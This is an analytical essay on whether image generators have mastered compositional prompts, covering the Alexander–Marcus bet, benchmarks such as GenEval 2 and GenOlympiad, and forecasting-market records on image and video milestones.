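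Prompts about as hard as the bet's are a fairer test, and GPT-4o did well on the few that people reported, including Marcus's own scientist with the frisbee. A reader tried altered versions of two examples Marcus had used in 2022. GPT-4o correctly stacked a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, with a white cylinder nearby. It also drew a horse riding a cowboy, although ChatGPT first described a possible scene and asked whether the reader wanted it, which may have helped. Another reader, who suspected contamination, proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow and found the resulting picture convincing.

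These successes are some evidence against contamination as the main explanation, but nobody kept a full count of attempts, and people may have been more likely to mention successes than failures. Alexander told a worried reader that he had checked other prompts of the same difficulty and that the models did about as well on them. He didn't say how many he had tried.

The reader who tried the cowboy prompt got worse results with scenes that Marcus had posted in *Image generation* that June. GPT-4o made many mistakes when asked for a woman writing with her left hand while her watch showed 3:20. When the reader asked for a rose bush on top of a dog, it drew a bush growing out of the dog, which the reader considered a fair reading of a ridiculous request.

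Marcus had run a similar check on DALL-E 3. He added a bowl of cherries to his old prompt about a horse riding an astronaut, because people had already discussed the original widely. None of the pictures showed a horse riding an astronaut. He tried it only once and didn't report a run of the original wording. Still, DALL-E 3 failed on an altered version of the prompt and GPT-4o passed on a different one, as one would expect if the ability itself had improved.

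Publishing prompts had also done little by itself to help earlier generators pass them. The bet's prompts had been public for nineteen months when DALL-E 3 failed three of them. Davis's report gives a larger example, a set of 17 prompts about unusual objects and body parts that he and Marcus first put to DALL-E 2 in autumn 2022. Davis ran them on ChatGPT in November 2024 and again in July 2025, allowing three tries each time and explaining after each failure what was wrong. ChatGPT failed 11 of the 17 in 2024 and four in 2025.

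The rabbit with four ears, which had failed three times in 2024, came out right at once. The airplane with eagle's wings also had its ordinary wings. The coffee cup with many holes was still shown holding coffee, even after ChatGPT agreed that this was impossible. Between the two runs, OpenAI had released GPT-4o's own image generator, which is a more natural explanation for the improvement than the prompts having been online for two more seasons.

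None of this rules out that a company deliberately trained its generator on the bet's prompts. Alexander doubted that he and Vitor were important enough for anyone to bother, and argued that written discussion couldn't help a generator without correct pictures. The second argument is weak, because by then people had published generated pictures of several of the scenes, some of them correct. The companies also had the means, since Surge AI, whose raters had judged the prompts twice, employs people who write prompts for training image generators. But there is no evidence that anyone did this, and one reader offered to bet $20 that any fair test would clear the generator.

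Another reader suggested a better design that would have avoided the argument. The two sides would agree on ten prompts, pick five at random to publish and leave the other five with Gwern. Everyone could then follow progress on the public prompts, and the secret ones would settle the bet.

### Most of the parts, a third of the wholes

Marcus's other objection, that a handful of scenes can't show how general an ability is, stands even if GPT-4o learned nothing from the published prompts. Researchers try to get around this by generating hundreds of prompts from a fixed set of rules. The best-known such test, GenEval (2023), has 553 prompts that ask for one or two objects, for colours, for positions, or for two to four of the same object. Software scores the pictures, using an object detector to find the objects and CLIP to identify their colours.

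*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's scores with more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, scored 44.8% with the software and 42.5% with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google generator better known as Nano Banana, scored 75.4% with the software and 93.1% with people. The software's detector had stayed the same while the pictures changed. It was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them, and it failed to recognize a good picture of one.

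People accepted 96.7% of Nano Banana's pictures when a language model expanded the prompts first, which left GenEval almost no room to measure improvement. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem with the marking. The software had failed 227 pictures from one method, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. A language model is a less trustworthy judge than a panel of people, but the disagreement is large. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) still gives GenEval scores, but only for comparison with older work.

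Kamath and colleagues therefore built a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts. They measured a prompt's length in "atoms", meaning the objects, properties, numbers and relations it specifies. "A blue sheep playing with three pigs" has five atoms. The longest prompts have ten, such as one describing seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. A program combined the words mostly at random, so few of these scenes are likely to exist. Annotators checked each atom separately, and a prompt counted as correct only if all its atoms were correct.

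| Generator | GenEval prompts correct | GenEval 2 atoms correct | GenEval 2 prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 92.8% | 69.7% | 19.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 95.3% | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 94.8% | 85.3% | 35.8% |
| Nano Banana | 96.7% | 84.4% | 32.3% |

Human judges gave all the scores in the table. Every generator except Stable Diffusion 2.1 received prompts that a language model had expanded.

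Kamath and colleagues found that the best generator got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the prompts. Most of that gap can be explained without any special difficulty in putting parts together, because a prompt is right only if all its atoms are. If each atom came out right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, a three-atom prompt would be right 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20% of the time. The average across the eight lengths in the test would be 38%, close to the observed figure.

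The four newest generators did worse on the longest prompts than their accuracy on individual atoms predicts. They averaged about 82% on atoms, which would give a success rate of around 13% with ten atoms, but the actual rate was close to zero. The cause could be something like the working-memory limit that Alexander proposed, or it could be that a ten-atom prompt can't avoid numbers and relations, which the generators handle worst. Qwen-Image, for example, got 99% of the objects right but only 60% of their relative positions.

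Commercial generators have improved since then, at least on tests that give credit for parts of a prompt. *UniGenBench++* (2025) scores skills separately, and gives Nano Banana 87.3% overall and its successor, Nano Banana Pro, 92.7%. The two scored 86.4% and 90.3% on quantities, and 77.3% and 85.7% on negation. A generator can score this well on separate skills and still get many whole pictures wrong. If it has a 90% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, it will fail a ten-part prompt about two times in three.

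*Graph2Scene* (2026) tested research methods on very long prompts, and every method left out objects, gave properties to the wrong objects and missed many of the relations. It did not test the newest commercial generators.

### Prompts chosen because they are hard

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) does test the newest commercial generators. The researchers set out to collect prompts that the best generators fail. They showed examples of good and bad tasks to the language model Claude Opus 5 and had it propose about 1,600 more. They discarded the poor and easy ones, using five generators to measure difficulty, and ended up with 801.

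The prompts come with easy and hard questions about the picture. For a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131, an easy question is whether the picture shows many dice, and the hard ones are whether there are 23 and whether they add up to 131. A picture passes under the strict rule only if every answer is right. Software first draws a box around each object, or a line along a pointer, and an AI model then answers the questions. Hu and colleagues found that the model's answers to the hard questions matched people's 68% of the time without these boxes and lines, and 91.5% with them.

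| System | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (GPT-4o's generator) | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 6.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 55.8% |
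| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% | 58.4% |

The generator that won Alexander's bet passes about one in twenty of these prompts. This is very weak evidence of how it does on ordinary prompts, because Hu and colleagues kept only the hard ones. GPT-Image-2 is at a further disadvantage because, unlike GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro, it was one of the five generators they used to decide which prompts were hard.

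Most of the prompts also require something besides composition. One gives the results of two football matches and describes the captain of the bottom team as celebrating, without naming the team. A generator could parse the whole prompt correctly and still draw the wrong captain because it got the league table wrong.

For compositionality, the prompts that Hu and colleagues rejected are more informative than the ones they kept. One asked for a still life with eight relations to satisfy at once, such as an orange bottle behind a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. GPT-Image-2 got it right. Hu and colleagues therefore listed it as an example of what not to write, noting that GPT-Image-2 is good at complex relations among many objects. (The prompt insists on exactly eight objects but names ten, so strictly speaking no picture could satisfy it.)

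This was a single informal trial, and ByteDance's Seedream failed the same prompt. But the still life prompt specifies ten objects, nearly all with a given colour, in eight relations, far more than any of the bet's prompts and at least as much as Marcus's stage. Less than three years earlier, DALL-E 3 had failed the raven and llama prompts, which have two relations each. GPT-Image-2 couldn't, however, put exactly 37 red candies on a table.

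More tries would not help much with failures like that. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 on the whole test twice, and 702 of the 801 prompts got the same score both times. A best-of-ten rule helps a generator that fails by chance, but most of these failures seem consistent.

Having a language model think about the prompt first helps more, as Alexander had guessed. GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Most of the gain came from tasks whose answer can be worked out in advance and put into words, such as a hidden sum. On spatial tasks, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so planning in words is apparently not enough when the difficulty is where to place things.

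GPT-6 Astra, a general model that drew by writing a program, did better than every image generator. It had web access, which the others may not have had, and its pictures were less attractive. Its advantage on quantities makes sense, since a program can repeat the same instruction 37 times. A reader of Alexander's post had noticed something similar in 2025. GPT-4o kept drawing clocks with their hands at ten past ten, whatever time the prompt gave, but when the reader asked for code that would draw a clock, the code it wrote was at least an attempt at the right time. In such cases the model seems to have understood the request and failed at the drawing. Marcus had concluded the opposite in 2022, blaming the horse-and-astronaut failure on language understanding.

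Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 has held up so far. In October 2026, researchers could still produce hundreds of failures after telling Claude to propose only tasks where "a layman can tell right from wrong in one look". But the failures have changed, since the researchers had to search deliberately to collect them, and many depend on arithmetic or physics rather than on who is carrying what.

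### Offers to bet

Alexander ended his post by inviting people who disagreed to bet with him, and Marcus ended his reply by asking "Want another bet?" Neither proposed any terms, and it is unclear whether anyone accepted Marcus's offer. Before betting on Marcus's prediction, the two sides would have to agree on how long he may search, how often a generator has to fail, and whether 36 candies instead of 37 is a failure of compositionality or only of counting.

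Two of Alexander's readers proposed more specific bets. One offered to bet him $25 that by the end of 2028 no generator would be able to draw a man in a suit folded over and reaching behind his calves for a baseball. That would be easy to judge, but it tests anatomy at least as much as language. The other offered to bet $100 that the best generator of 2028 would still fail if a prompt contained enough conditions, and was willing to stop the test at a million conditions. This bet is safe but not very informative, because a human artist would fail too.

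The closest thing to a public forecast of Marcus's prediction is a Manifold market on whether he will still be able to get large language models to make egregious errors in 2028. In June 2026 it had 385 traders, and its price implied a 40% chance that he would. The market covers language models in general and requires egregious errors, whereas Marcus predicted only that clear failures of compositionality would be easy to find, so the market could resolve No even if he is right. Alexander wrote the question, so he decides what counts as egregious.

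## Questions on image and video milestones, 2019 to 2026

People were forecasting synthetic video on Metaculus long before Alexander made his bet. On the question *A is in the I of the beholder #1*, subtitled "Wait, is this video for real?", 103 forecasters gave a 63% chance of Yes. On its companion, *A is in the I of the beholder #2* (2016), subtitled "Wow this AI is very realistic", 110 forecasters gave a 41% chance. Both questions resolved No.

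### A two-minute video

In September 2019, Metaculus users began forecasting when an AI model would produce a realistic two-minute video of at least 256 by 256 pixels, a much lower resolution than ordinary television. Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019) closed to new forecasts at the end of 2021, with a median forecast of 29 January 2023 and the middle half of the probability between June 2022 and December 2023.

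That forecast was probably too early. The forecasters had expected a 75% chance of success by the time OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, and Sora's clips lasted a minute at most. There is no official answer to compare with the forecast, because the question was still unresolved in August 2025 and isn't scheduled to resolve until January 2031. The word "realistic" may be part of what makes it hard to resolve, since someone has to decide which video first met that description.

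AI researchers' forecast for a related task was too late. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a survey in which they predicted dates for a list of milestones. One was to watch a video and build a 3D model of the scene good enough to produce a new video from a different angle. The median forecast was 2026. Alexander judged that AI had done it in 2021, though he called this kind of dating hard and subjective.

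The safest forecast was on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix*. The crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance that Netflix or one of five other large streaming services would release an AI-generated film or episode before 1 September 2023. It had to last at least 20 minutes, and AI had to make more than a few scenes. Footage that people had filmed and fed into an AI tool was allowed, but an AI-written script shot conventionally was not. No service released one, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.0001. That score is weak evidence of how well forecasters understood the technology, because a streaming company would also have had to approve and schedule the release within months.

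### Spelling

Image generators were bad at spelling in early 2023, and several Manifold users created markets about it. For *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023), the market's creator would ask Midjourney on 1 December for 20 pictures of an overgrown concrete building with a neon sign saying "Pizza", and at least ten had to spell the word correctly. When the market opened in March, one picture in 20 did. A later retest gave the same score, and the market resolved No.

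Midjourney would have passed on the first day if the rule had accepted the best picture in the batch. A generator that spells the word correctly 5% of the time has about a one in a hundred million chance of passing under the actual rule. Both rules would fit the market's title, though they test very different things.

One trader called the price history "a good example of the AI bias on Manifold". Another replied that the market had been about one company's software update, not about what AI could do. DALL-E 3 could already handle the exact prompt, and Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had said that text worked internally and that the company was deciding whether to include it. At one point in 2023, traders put the chance of success between 36% and 39%. In December 2023, Midjourney released a new version with some ability to draw text.

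A harder test, Manifold's *Will DALL-E 4 be able to generate an image*, requires the successor to DALL-E 3 to draw people holding signs with the first ten words of New York Times articles. At least 20 of 40 pictures must match the text exactly, including punctuation. If errors in different words are independent, that takes about 93% accuracy on each word. In September 2024, traders gave it a 61% chance of succeeding by the deadline in 2028. Traders on another Manifold market were less hopeful about the near future, and its last price implied an 84% chance that AI images would still be "full of funny spelling errors" on 1 January 2025.

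In Manifold's *Will any AI by OpenAI be able to create images*, the task was to draw letters rotated by 90 degrees. A commenter thought the problem was the captions in the training data, which rarely mention that text is sideways. Machine-written captions, like those OpenAI used for DALL-E 3, might not help. When the commenter showed a rotated letter A to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can describe pictures, it described the letter as "a simple, black Penrose triangle". This is one person's explanation based on one picture, but it fits the pattern of DALL-E 3's failures, since OpenAI had found its captioning model unreliable about where objects were.

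### Tables on vases, and chessboards

One Manifold market tested spatial relations almost directly. Its prompts joined two randomly chosen nouns with "on", "under", "in" or "behind", as in "a table on a vase". A free generator had three tries at each of ten prompts and had to get at least eight right.

The prompts resemble the ones Conwell and Ullman gave DALL-E 2, so their results give a rough idea of the difficulty. People accepted 22% of its pictures as matching the prompt. At that rate, a generator would pass a prompt within three tries about 52% of the time, and would pass eight or more prompts out of ten about 7% of the time. To have an even chance of passing eight or more, it would need a success rate of about 36% per picture. These figures assume that all prompts are equally hard, but prompts made from random nouns certainly won't be.

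Drawing a chessboard's starting position tests both counting and layout, because all 32 pieces must be on the right squares. Manifold's *Will an AI image generation model successfully generate a proper chess board* required a generator to do this nine times out of ten from a single text prompt by 31 July 2025. GPT-4o came close that spring. One trader's best result was three correct boards out of four, though the queens were hard to tell from the kings. A generator that gets 75% of boards right has about a 24% chance of getting at least nine out of ten, and it needs about 84% for an even chance. In July the market's probability fell from 15% to 12%. It is unclear whether anyone met the requirement before the deadline.

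Traders found two ways around the problem. Either would have satisfied someone who just wanted a picture of a chessboard, but the market's creator, Hazel, rejected both. Hazel's own prompt gave ten perfect boards out of ten, but it included a picture, which other traders thought defeated the purpose. Another trader used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced the board by writing code, and Hazel ruled that Claude wasn't an image generator.

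People also make mistakes when judging images. In Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate correct images of a chess game*, which covered 2024, one trader rejected a board, saying its bottom left corner should have been white, but that corner is dark on a real chessboard.

### Waiting for OpenAI

Traders in the same chess market could easily confuse an announcement with a release. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, one trader wrote that the market would resolve Yes if GPT-4o counted. Another pointed out that the model didn't yet produce images. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o's image generation until March 2025, so Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* resolved No. OpenAI had shown GPT-4o's pictures well before the deadline, but the terms required a product that ordinary customers could use.

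Forecasters made the opposite mistake with Sora, expecting its release too late. In about October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) was 9 February 2025, with the middle half of the probability between 22 December 2024 and 11 May 2025. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, two months before the median date and earlier than that range. Only 15 forecasters took part.

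The question stayed open after the release. In July 2025, seven months later, Metaculus still showed a median of 11 July 2025 and a 23% chance that the release would come after 2025. Forecasters may have doubted that a release to paying customers was public enough, or most of them may have stopped following the question. In either case, the later median would badly misrepresent what people expected.

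Traders could test Sora themselves once they had access. The task in Manifold's *How many of 10 distinct objects will Sora depict* was to get ten objects into a video with a purely visual prompt that didn't include any of them. The targets in the first attempt were a chessboard, a bicycle helmet and a bridge, but only the chessboard appeared.

### Leopards, snakes and a goat like a rag doll

The Manifold user Jacy created two markets on animal videos and promised not to trade in them, because judging them would be partly subjective. The history of these markets shows that a question with a strict criterion can resolve No even while the technology visibly improves.

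Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* could resolve Yes only if an AI made video that people couldn't distinguish from a five-second clip of a real animal in action. Jacy's examples included a moth flapping its wings, a snake slithering and a whale jumping. Standing and walking weren't enough. Most of the animal had to be visible, and the AI couldn't just copy or rearrange real footage.

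The terms were otherwise generous. The background could be full of errors, and a company could choose its best clips from many attempts, as long as more than one was good. Jacy wanted to know whether AI had the intuitive grasp of animal movement that nearly every adult has, and thought a model could be very useful even if it failed 99 times in 100.

Jacy also roughly defined "indistinguishable" to mean that fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers would suspect the AI clip if it appeared in a YouTube compilation of 20 clips presented as real. Viewers also suspect real footage, which weakens the test. If 8% of them doubt a typical real clip, the AI clip can raise only slightly more suspicion and still pass, and if 12% do, the real clip itself would fail. Jacy recognized that the result would depend on how much people were thinking about AI, treated the test as a guide, and in practice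 decided by watching the clips.

The price reached 93% after OpenAI published its first Sora clips in February 2024. Jacy commented that none of the clips qualified and that 93% seemed too high. In one clip, a walking cat took two steps in a row with the same foot. In another, golden retriever puppies warped and shimmered, and snow hid much of the group. Jacy's favourite showed a dalmatian, but it was only walking, and it passed through some blinds. Jacy wrote that a Yes would require Sora to become much better or a competitor to overtake it.

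Traders lowered the price to 66% by September and 48% by mid-December, and the market resolved No at the end of the year. Some of the fall was due to time running out. If a good enough video had been equally likely to appear in any month, a 93% chance in mid-February would have shrunk to about 59% by mid-September and 12% by mid-December. The actual price was close to this estimate in September but four times as high in December. Sora had just come out, which may explain part of the gap. Traders may also have hoped that Jacy would accept an existing video.

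Jacy opened a second market with the same criteria for 2025, Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*. By the end of that year traders had Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, and they posted dozens of links. Jacy reviewed six of the videos:

| Video | Jacy's assessment |
|---|---|
| Dalmatian on an obstacle course | Its legs passed through solid objects |
| Wildlife documentary made with Veo 3.1 | Nearly all walking; a squirrel ran quite well, but the swimming lasted under five seconds |
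| Snake in a grocery store | Only a second or two of clear slithering |
| Snake in a desert | The likeliest to qualify, but too short, slow and simple |
| Jumping whale | Under five seconds, with fins that were probably too stiff |
| Snow leopard and mountain goat | The leopard moved well but probably too briefly; the goat moved like a rag doll |

The market resolved No on 30 January 2026. In early 2024, the main problem was that the animals moved wrongly. By the time the market resolved, the videos had clearly improved. Five of the six failed at least partly because the movement was too short, and Jacy praised the squirrel and the leopard. The obstacle course, the goat and perhaps the whale still had errors in the movement itself.

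The No decision was defensible under the terms, but it means only that nobody had shown Jacy enough good clips. One trader offered to generate more, and Jacy suggested focusing on an easy movement such as slithering. A determined user might have succeeded with a few hundred tries. Jacy had also made the length standard slightly stricter by asking for more than five seconds of movement, when the original terms compared the video with a five-second clip.

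Others described AI video very differently at the time. A deepfake researcher wrote in Fortune (2025) that deepfakes, or realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of people, could now reliably fool nonexperts in many everyday situations, especially in low-resolution video calls and on social media. Drew's *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds* reported a similar finding from Runway, which sells a video generator and so has an interest in the result. But a blurry face on a call is much easier to fake than five seconds of a whole animal leaping.

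*Tail Wagging Cats* (2025), a veterinary report from the same month, suggests how both views could be right. It examined the 29 videos in one generator's press release, 12 of which featured animals. According to the report, AI animal videos are realistic and convincing but simplify the animals' behaviour. Jacy's terms didn't require a video to satisfy experts, so that objection wouldn't have counted.

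### Believable photos of anyone

Nearly 500 traders have bet on whether, by the end of 2027, AI will be able to make almost any photo from a description and some sample pictures of the people in it. Daniel Reeves, who created the Manifold market, *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?*, has bet on No. The photo may include up to five people. It has to look real to someone who knows them only from the samples, but it doesn't have to survive forensic analysis. Outsiders must be able to get one within an hour for no more than $100. Like Alexander, Reeves uses a best-of-ten rule.

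Reeves only later noticed that the market combines two questions: whether the photos look real and whether the generator can follow the description. Reeves considered the second much harder. DALL-E 3 had failed badly when asked for a person touching their nose with a toe, balancing a running laptop on a little finger and looking warily at a polka-dotted squirrel. Reeves counted five elements in this prompt and thought a prompt with up to ten would be fair.

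With ten elements, small differences in reliability matter a great deal, even with ten tries. A generator that gets each element right 90% of the time, independently, almost always succeeds, while one that gets each right 70% of the time succeeds only about a quarter of the time. But the market also resolves No if the generator can't follow some perfectly clear descriptions even after several rewordings. One trader complained that the AI would have to satisfy Gary Marcus.

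Reeves suspected that a Yes might require human-level AI, much as Vitor had thought of the stained-glass problem. After DALL-E 3 came out, when the price was 80%, Reeves put the chance at close to 50%. The price then fell to 70% and reached 66% on 30 November 2024, although generators had not become worse. It had risen to 72% by July 2025, after GPT-4o's image generator came out, and was 81% in May and June 2026.

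When OpenAI released that generator, one trader asked whether the milestone had "just happened". Reeves later wrote that a system meeting all the criteria didn't quite exist yet, even inside the leading companies. Other traders thought the technology was nearly good enough and that the remaining obstacle was censorship, since companies block many pictures of real people. The terms allow a company to filter narrow categories such as nudity, but not so broadly that the filter hides an inability to draw arbitrary scenes. Reeves was inclined to resolve the market Yes if a company released a suitable product and the law then forced the company to shut it down.

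Manifold's *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* has a stricter standard for realism. It depends on whether its creator knows of any method for analysing video that keeps the rates of missed fakes and false alarms both below 15%. The price was 68% in March 2026.

By then people were also betting real money on which company had the best generator. Orrery's *Will Recraft have the best Text-to-Image AI at the end of September* (2026) tracks one such question on Polymarket, a prediction market. On 28 July the price implied a 6% chance for Recraft, down from about 28% a week earlier. A public leaderboard settles the question, so nobody has to argue over whether an image matches its prompt. But the result only shows which company is ahead, so it doesn't show whether any generator can do a particular task.

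### The forecasts together

The table puts the open questions last.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is this video for real?" | 63% | No | Too high |
| "Wow this AI is very realistic" (2016) | 41% | No | Somewhat too high |
| Realistic two-minute video (2019) | Median January 2023, as of December 2021 | Unresolved in August 2025 | Probably too early |
| Image model wins Alexander's bet in 2023 | Metaculus 90%, Manifold 62% | No | Too high |
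| Midjourney spells "Pizza" in half its pictures by December 2023 | 36% to 39% during 2023 | No | Somewhat too high |
| AI film or episode on a large streaming service by September 2023 | 1% | No | Almost none |
| Realistic animal movement before 2025 | 93% in February 2024, 66% in September, 48% in December | No | Too high |
| Sora's public release | Median 9 February 2025, as of October 2024 | 9 December 2024 | Two months too late |
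| Realistic animal movement before 2026 | – | No | – |
| Believable photos of anyone by the end of 2027 | 66% in November 2024, 72% in July 2025, 81% in June 2026 | Open | – |
| Indistinguishable human deepfakes before 2030 | 68% in March 2026 | Open | – |

Six of the resolved yes-or-no questions have a forecast to compare with the outcome, and all six resolved No. Even the lowest price for each question, taken together, implied that two or three would resolve Yes. If those prices had been accurate and the outcomes independent, all six would have resolved No about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that forecasters expected too much.

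### Forecasts of AI in general

Studies of general AI forecasting have mostly found the opposite error, at least for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed forecasts that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had a clear resolution by June 2023. Forecasters gave a range of probabilities for numerical outcomes, such as the best score on a benchmark by a given date.

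To look for bias, Prieto checked where each actual result fell in the forecast range. If forecasters are unbiased, results should land above the median about half the time and above the 90th percentile about one time in ten. If results keep landing near the top, forecasters are expecting too little. Prieto found no bias across all the questions, because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

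Some of the tournament's biggest surprises came from questions on image benchmarks, text benchmarks, computing power and economics. Prieto saw no common cause and didn't think these were near misses. Image benchmark scores measure something different from a judge's opinion of a picture. For example, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) is about how well computers classify images. Its median forecast is 204, and it is due to resolve on 13 December 2026.

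Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a smaller experiment on benchmarks, the best known of which covered mathematics and multiple-choice exams. In 2021, the forecasters he commissioned expected the best score on the mathematics test to be 12.7% by the middle of 2022. It was 50.3%, mostly because of one system, Google's Minerva. A year later, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were well calibrated, but those on Hypermind, a rival forecasting site, were still far too low for the exams. The forecasters who did best in 2023 had made their predictions after Minerva's jump, so they had good reason to expect fast progress.

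*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Like the experts, Todd expected too little, predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September.

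Other forecasters did much better on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also nearly right about a test of AI research skills. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. On a test of simple computer tasks, they forecast 60%, and the best score was 72.6%. These larger errors were too low, like those in the forecasts Todd reviewed.

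### Why pictures could be different

None of the forecasts that Todd and Epoch AI describe were about image or video generators, so forecasters could have underestimated AI at mathematics and overestimated it at animal videos. The difference could also come from the way people write the questions. Benchmark forecasters predict a score, while milestone questions set a threshold, often at something current generators can't do. If a generator improves from terrible to nearly good enough, its benchmark score rises a lot, but a yes-or-no question still resolves No.

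For example, a forecaster who predicted in February 2024 that videos of animal movement would be much better by the end of 2025 was right, but lost money if they bet on Yes in either market because of that prediction. The same person could have been too confident about Jacy even while being too cautious about a benchmark.

Several of the questions that resolved No also depended on things other than progress in AI. For a Yes, Midjourney had to add text to its product, and a streaming service had to release a film. But Sora came out earlier than forecasters expected, and AI produced video from new angles about five years before the experts' median date. Both of those questions asked when something would happen, so the event could come earlier or later than forecast.

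Six resolved questions are far too few to separate these explanations, especially as some of the questions overlap. Two come from the same series, and another two involve image generators that traders were judging in the same year. People also tend to write questions about whatever has just impressed or amused them. Few would have opened a market on whether a generator could draw an ordinary dog, though it would have resolved Yes.

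How accurate a forecast looks can depend on the date chosen to score it. In the first animal market, the February price had a Brier score of 0.86, the September price 0.44 and the mid-December price 0.23. A coin flip would score 0.25, so the February price was much worse than chance, the September price was worse and the mid-December price was slightly better. Prices should be more accurate close to a deadline, because forecasters have more information and there is less time for surprises. It is therefore unfair to compare one question's early price with another's final price.

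Unresolved questions also distort the record. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones a 40% chance of happening within ten years, and four happen, all in the first three years. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but after three years the only resolved questions are the four Yeses, so the forecasters look much too pessimistic. The other six questions resolve No only at the end of the decade. Forty-two of the questions in Prieto's tournament still had no clear resolution when the analysis came out, and the longest ran for more than six years.

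The bias can also make forecasters look too optimistic. Most of the image and video questions that resolved No had deadlines within a year or two, while Reeves's market on believable photos and the one on ten-word signs can still resolve Yes. If both do, the record of resolved questions will look considerably less overoptimistic. The question on two-minute video can't be counted either way until Metaculus decides whether and when it happened.

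## 2022 to 2026: forecasts of a full film made from a prompt

Other questions require a whole film, not just the few seconds of convincing animal movement in Jacy's markets. In May 2022, a month before Alexander and Vitor made their bet, Metaculus users began forecasting when an AI-generated film would top a streaming chart. Many more people have bet on *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*, a Manifold question that Alexander created in early 2023. It requires the AI to make the film from a prompt.

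Alexander's example prompt is "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The film should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production. It can be recognizable as AI-made, as long as it's "pretty good". The developer can keep the AI private, but there has to be confirmation that it exists.

In February 2023, Alexander himself gave a 2% chance that within five years AI would make films to order equal in quality to big-budget ones, and a 40% chance that it would make a short cartoon clip that roughly matched the request. A few days later, in response, Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) gave 6% and 75%. Scene Wiki's *Star Trek*, a page in an online archive of Alexander's blog, preserves his predictions.

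A year later the market stood at about 30%. The wording explains only part of the gap. The 2% was for a film "equal in quality" to studio films, a higher standard than the market's "pretty good", and Alexander had imagined paying the AI two dollars, whereas the market sets no limit on cost. One trader took the 2% as a sign that Alexander wouldn't stretch the terms to resolve the market Yes. Another worried that he would accept a film in which the characters' legs blended together.

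Traders have also argued about what counts as a prompt. One asked whether it could be long enough to include a complete script. Others thought the example ruled this out and the AI would have to write its own script. In 2026 a trader sensibly suggested that a system built from many models should count if one person could get a film from 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films from 20,000 seconds. Under this test, people could spend years building the system but couldn't do fresh work on each film.

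### The price through three events

The market rose from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). Alexander didn't know why the price had fallen in the months before. A reader of the blog recalled that one trader had retired from Manifold and sold all their shares, which would mean the fall had nothing to do with video generators.

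Google's Veo 3, which generates sound as well as video, hardly moved the market when it came out in May 2025. One trader on Manifold thought this showed the price was well calibrated, and another replied that the evidence was consistent with many explanations. Traders who already expected a generator this good by mid-2025 had no reason to change their minds. They may also have noticed that its clips lasted only eight seconds.

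On 24 March 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would wind down the products that used its video models. The Wall Street Journal's report, which a trader quoted on Manifold, listed the Sora app, a version for developers and video inside ChatGPT. Another trader bought No shares on the news and later felt the purchase had been "a little hasty".

| Date | Price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
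| Early February 2024 | About 30% | Before the Sora preview |
| Mid-February 2024 | About 40% | Just after the preview |
| Around the start of 2025 | 37% to 40% | OpenAI had released Sora |
| May 2025 | 38% | Just after Veo 3 |
| April 2026 | 26% | Weeks after the Sora shutdown |
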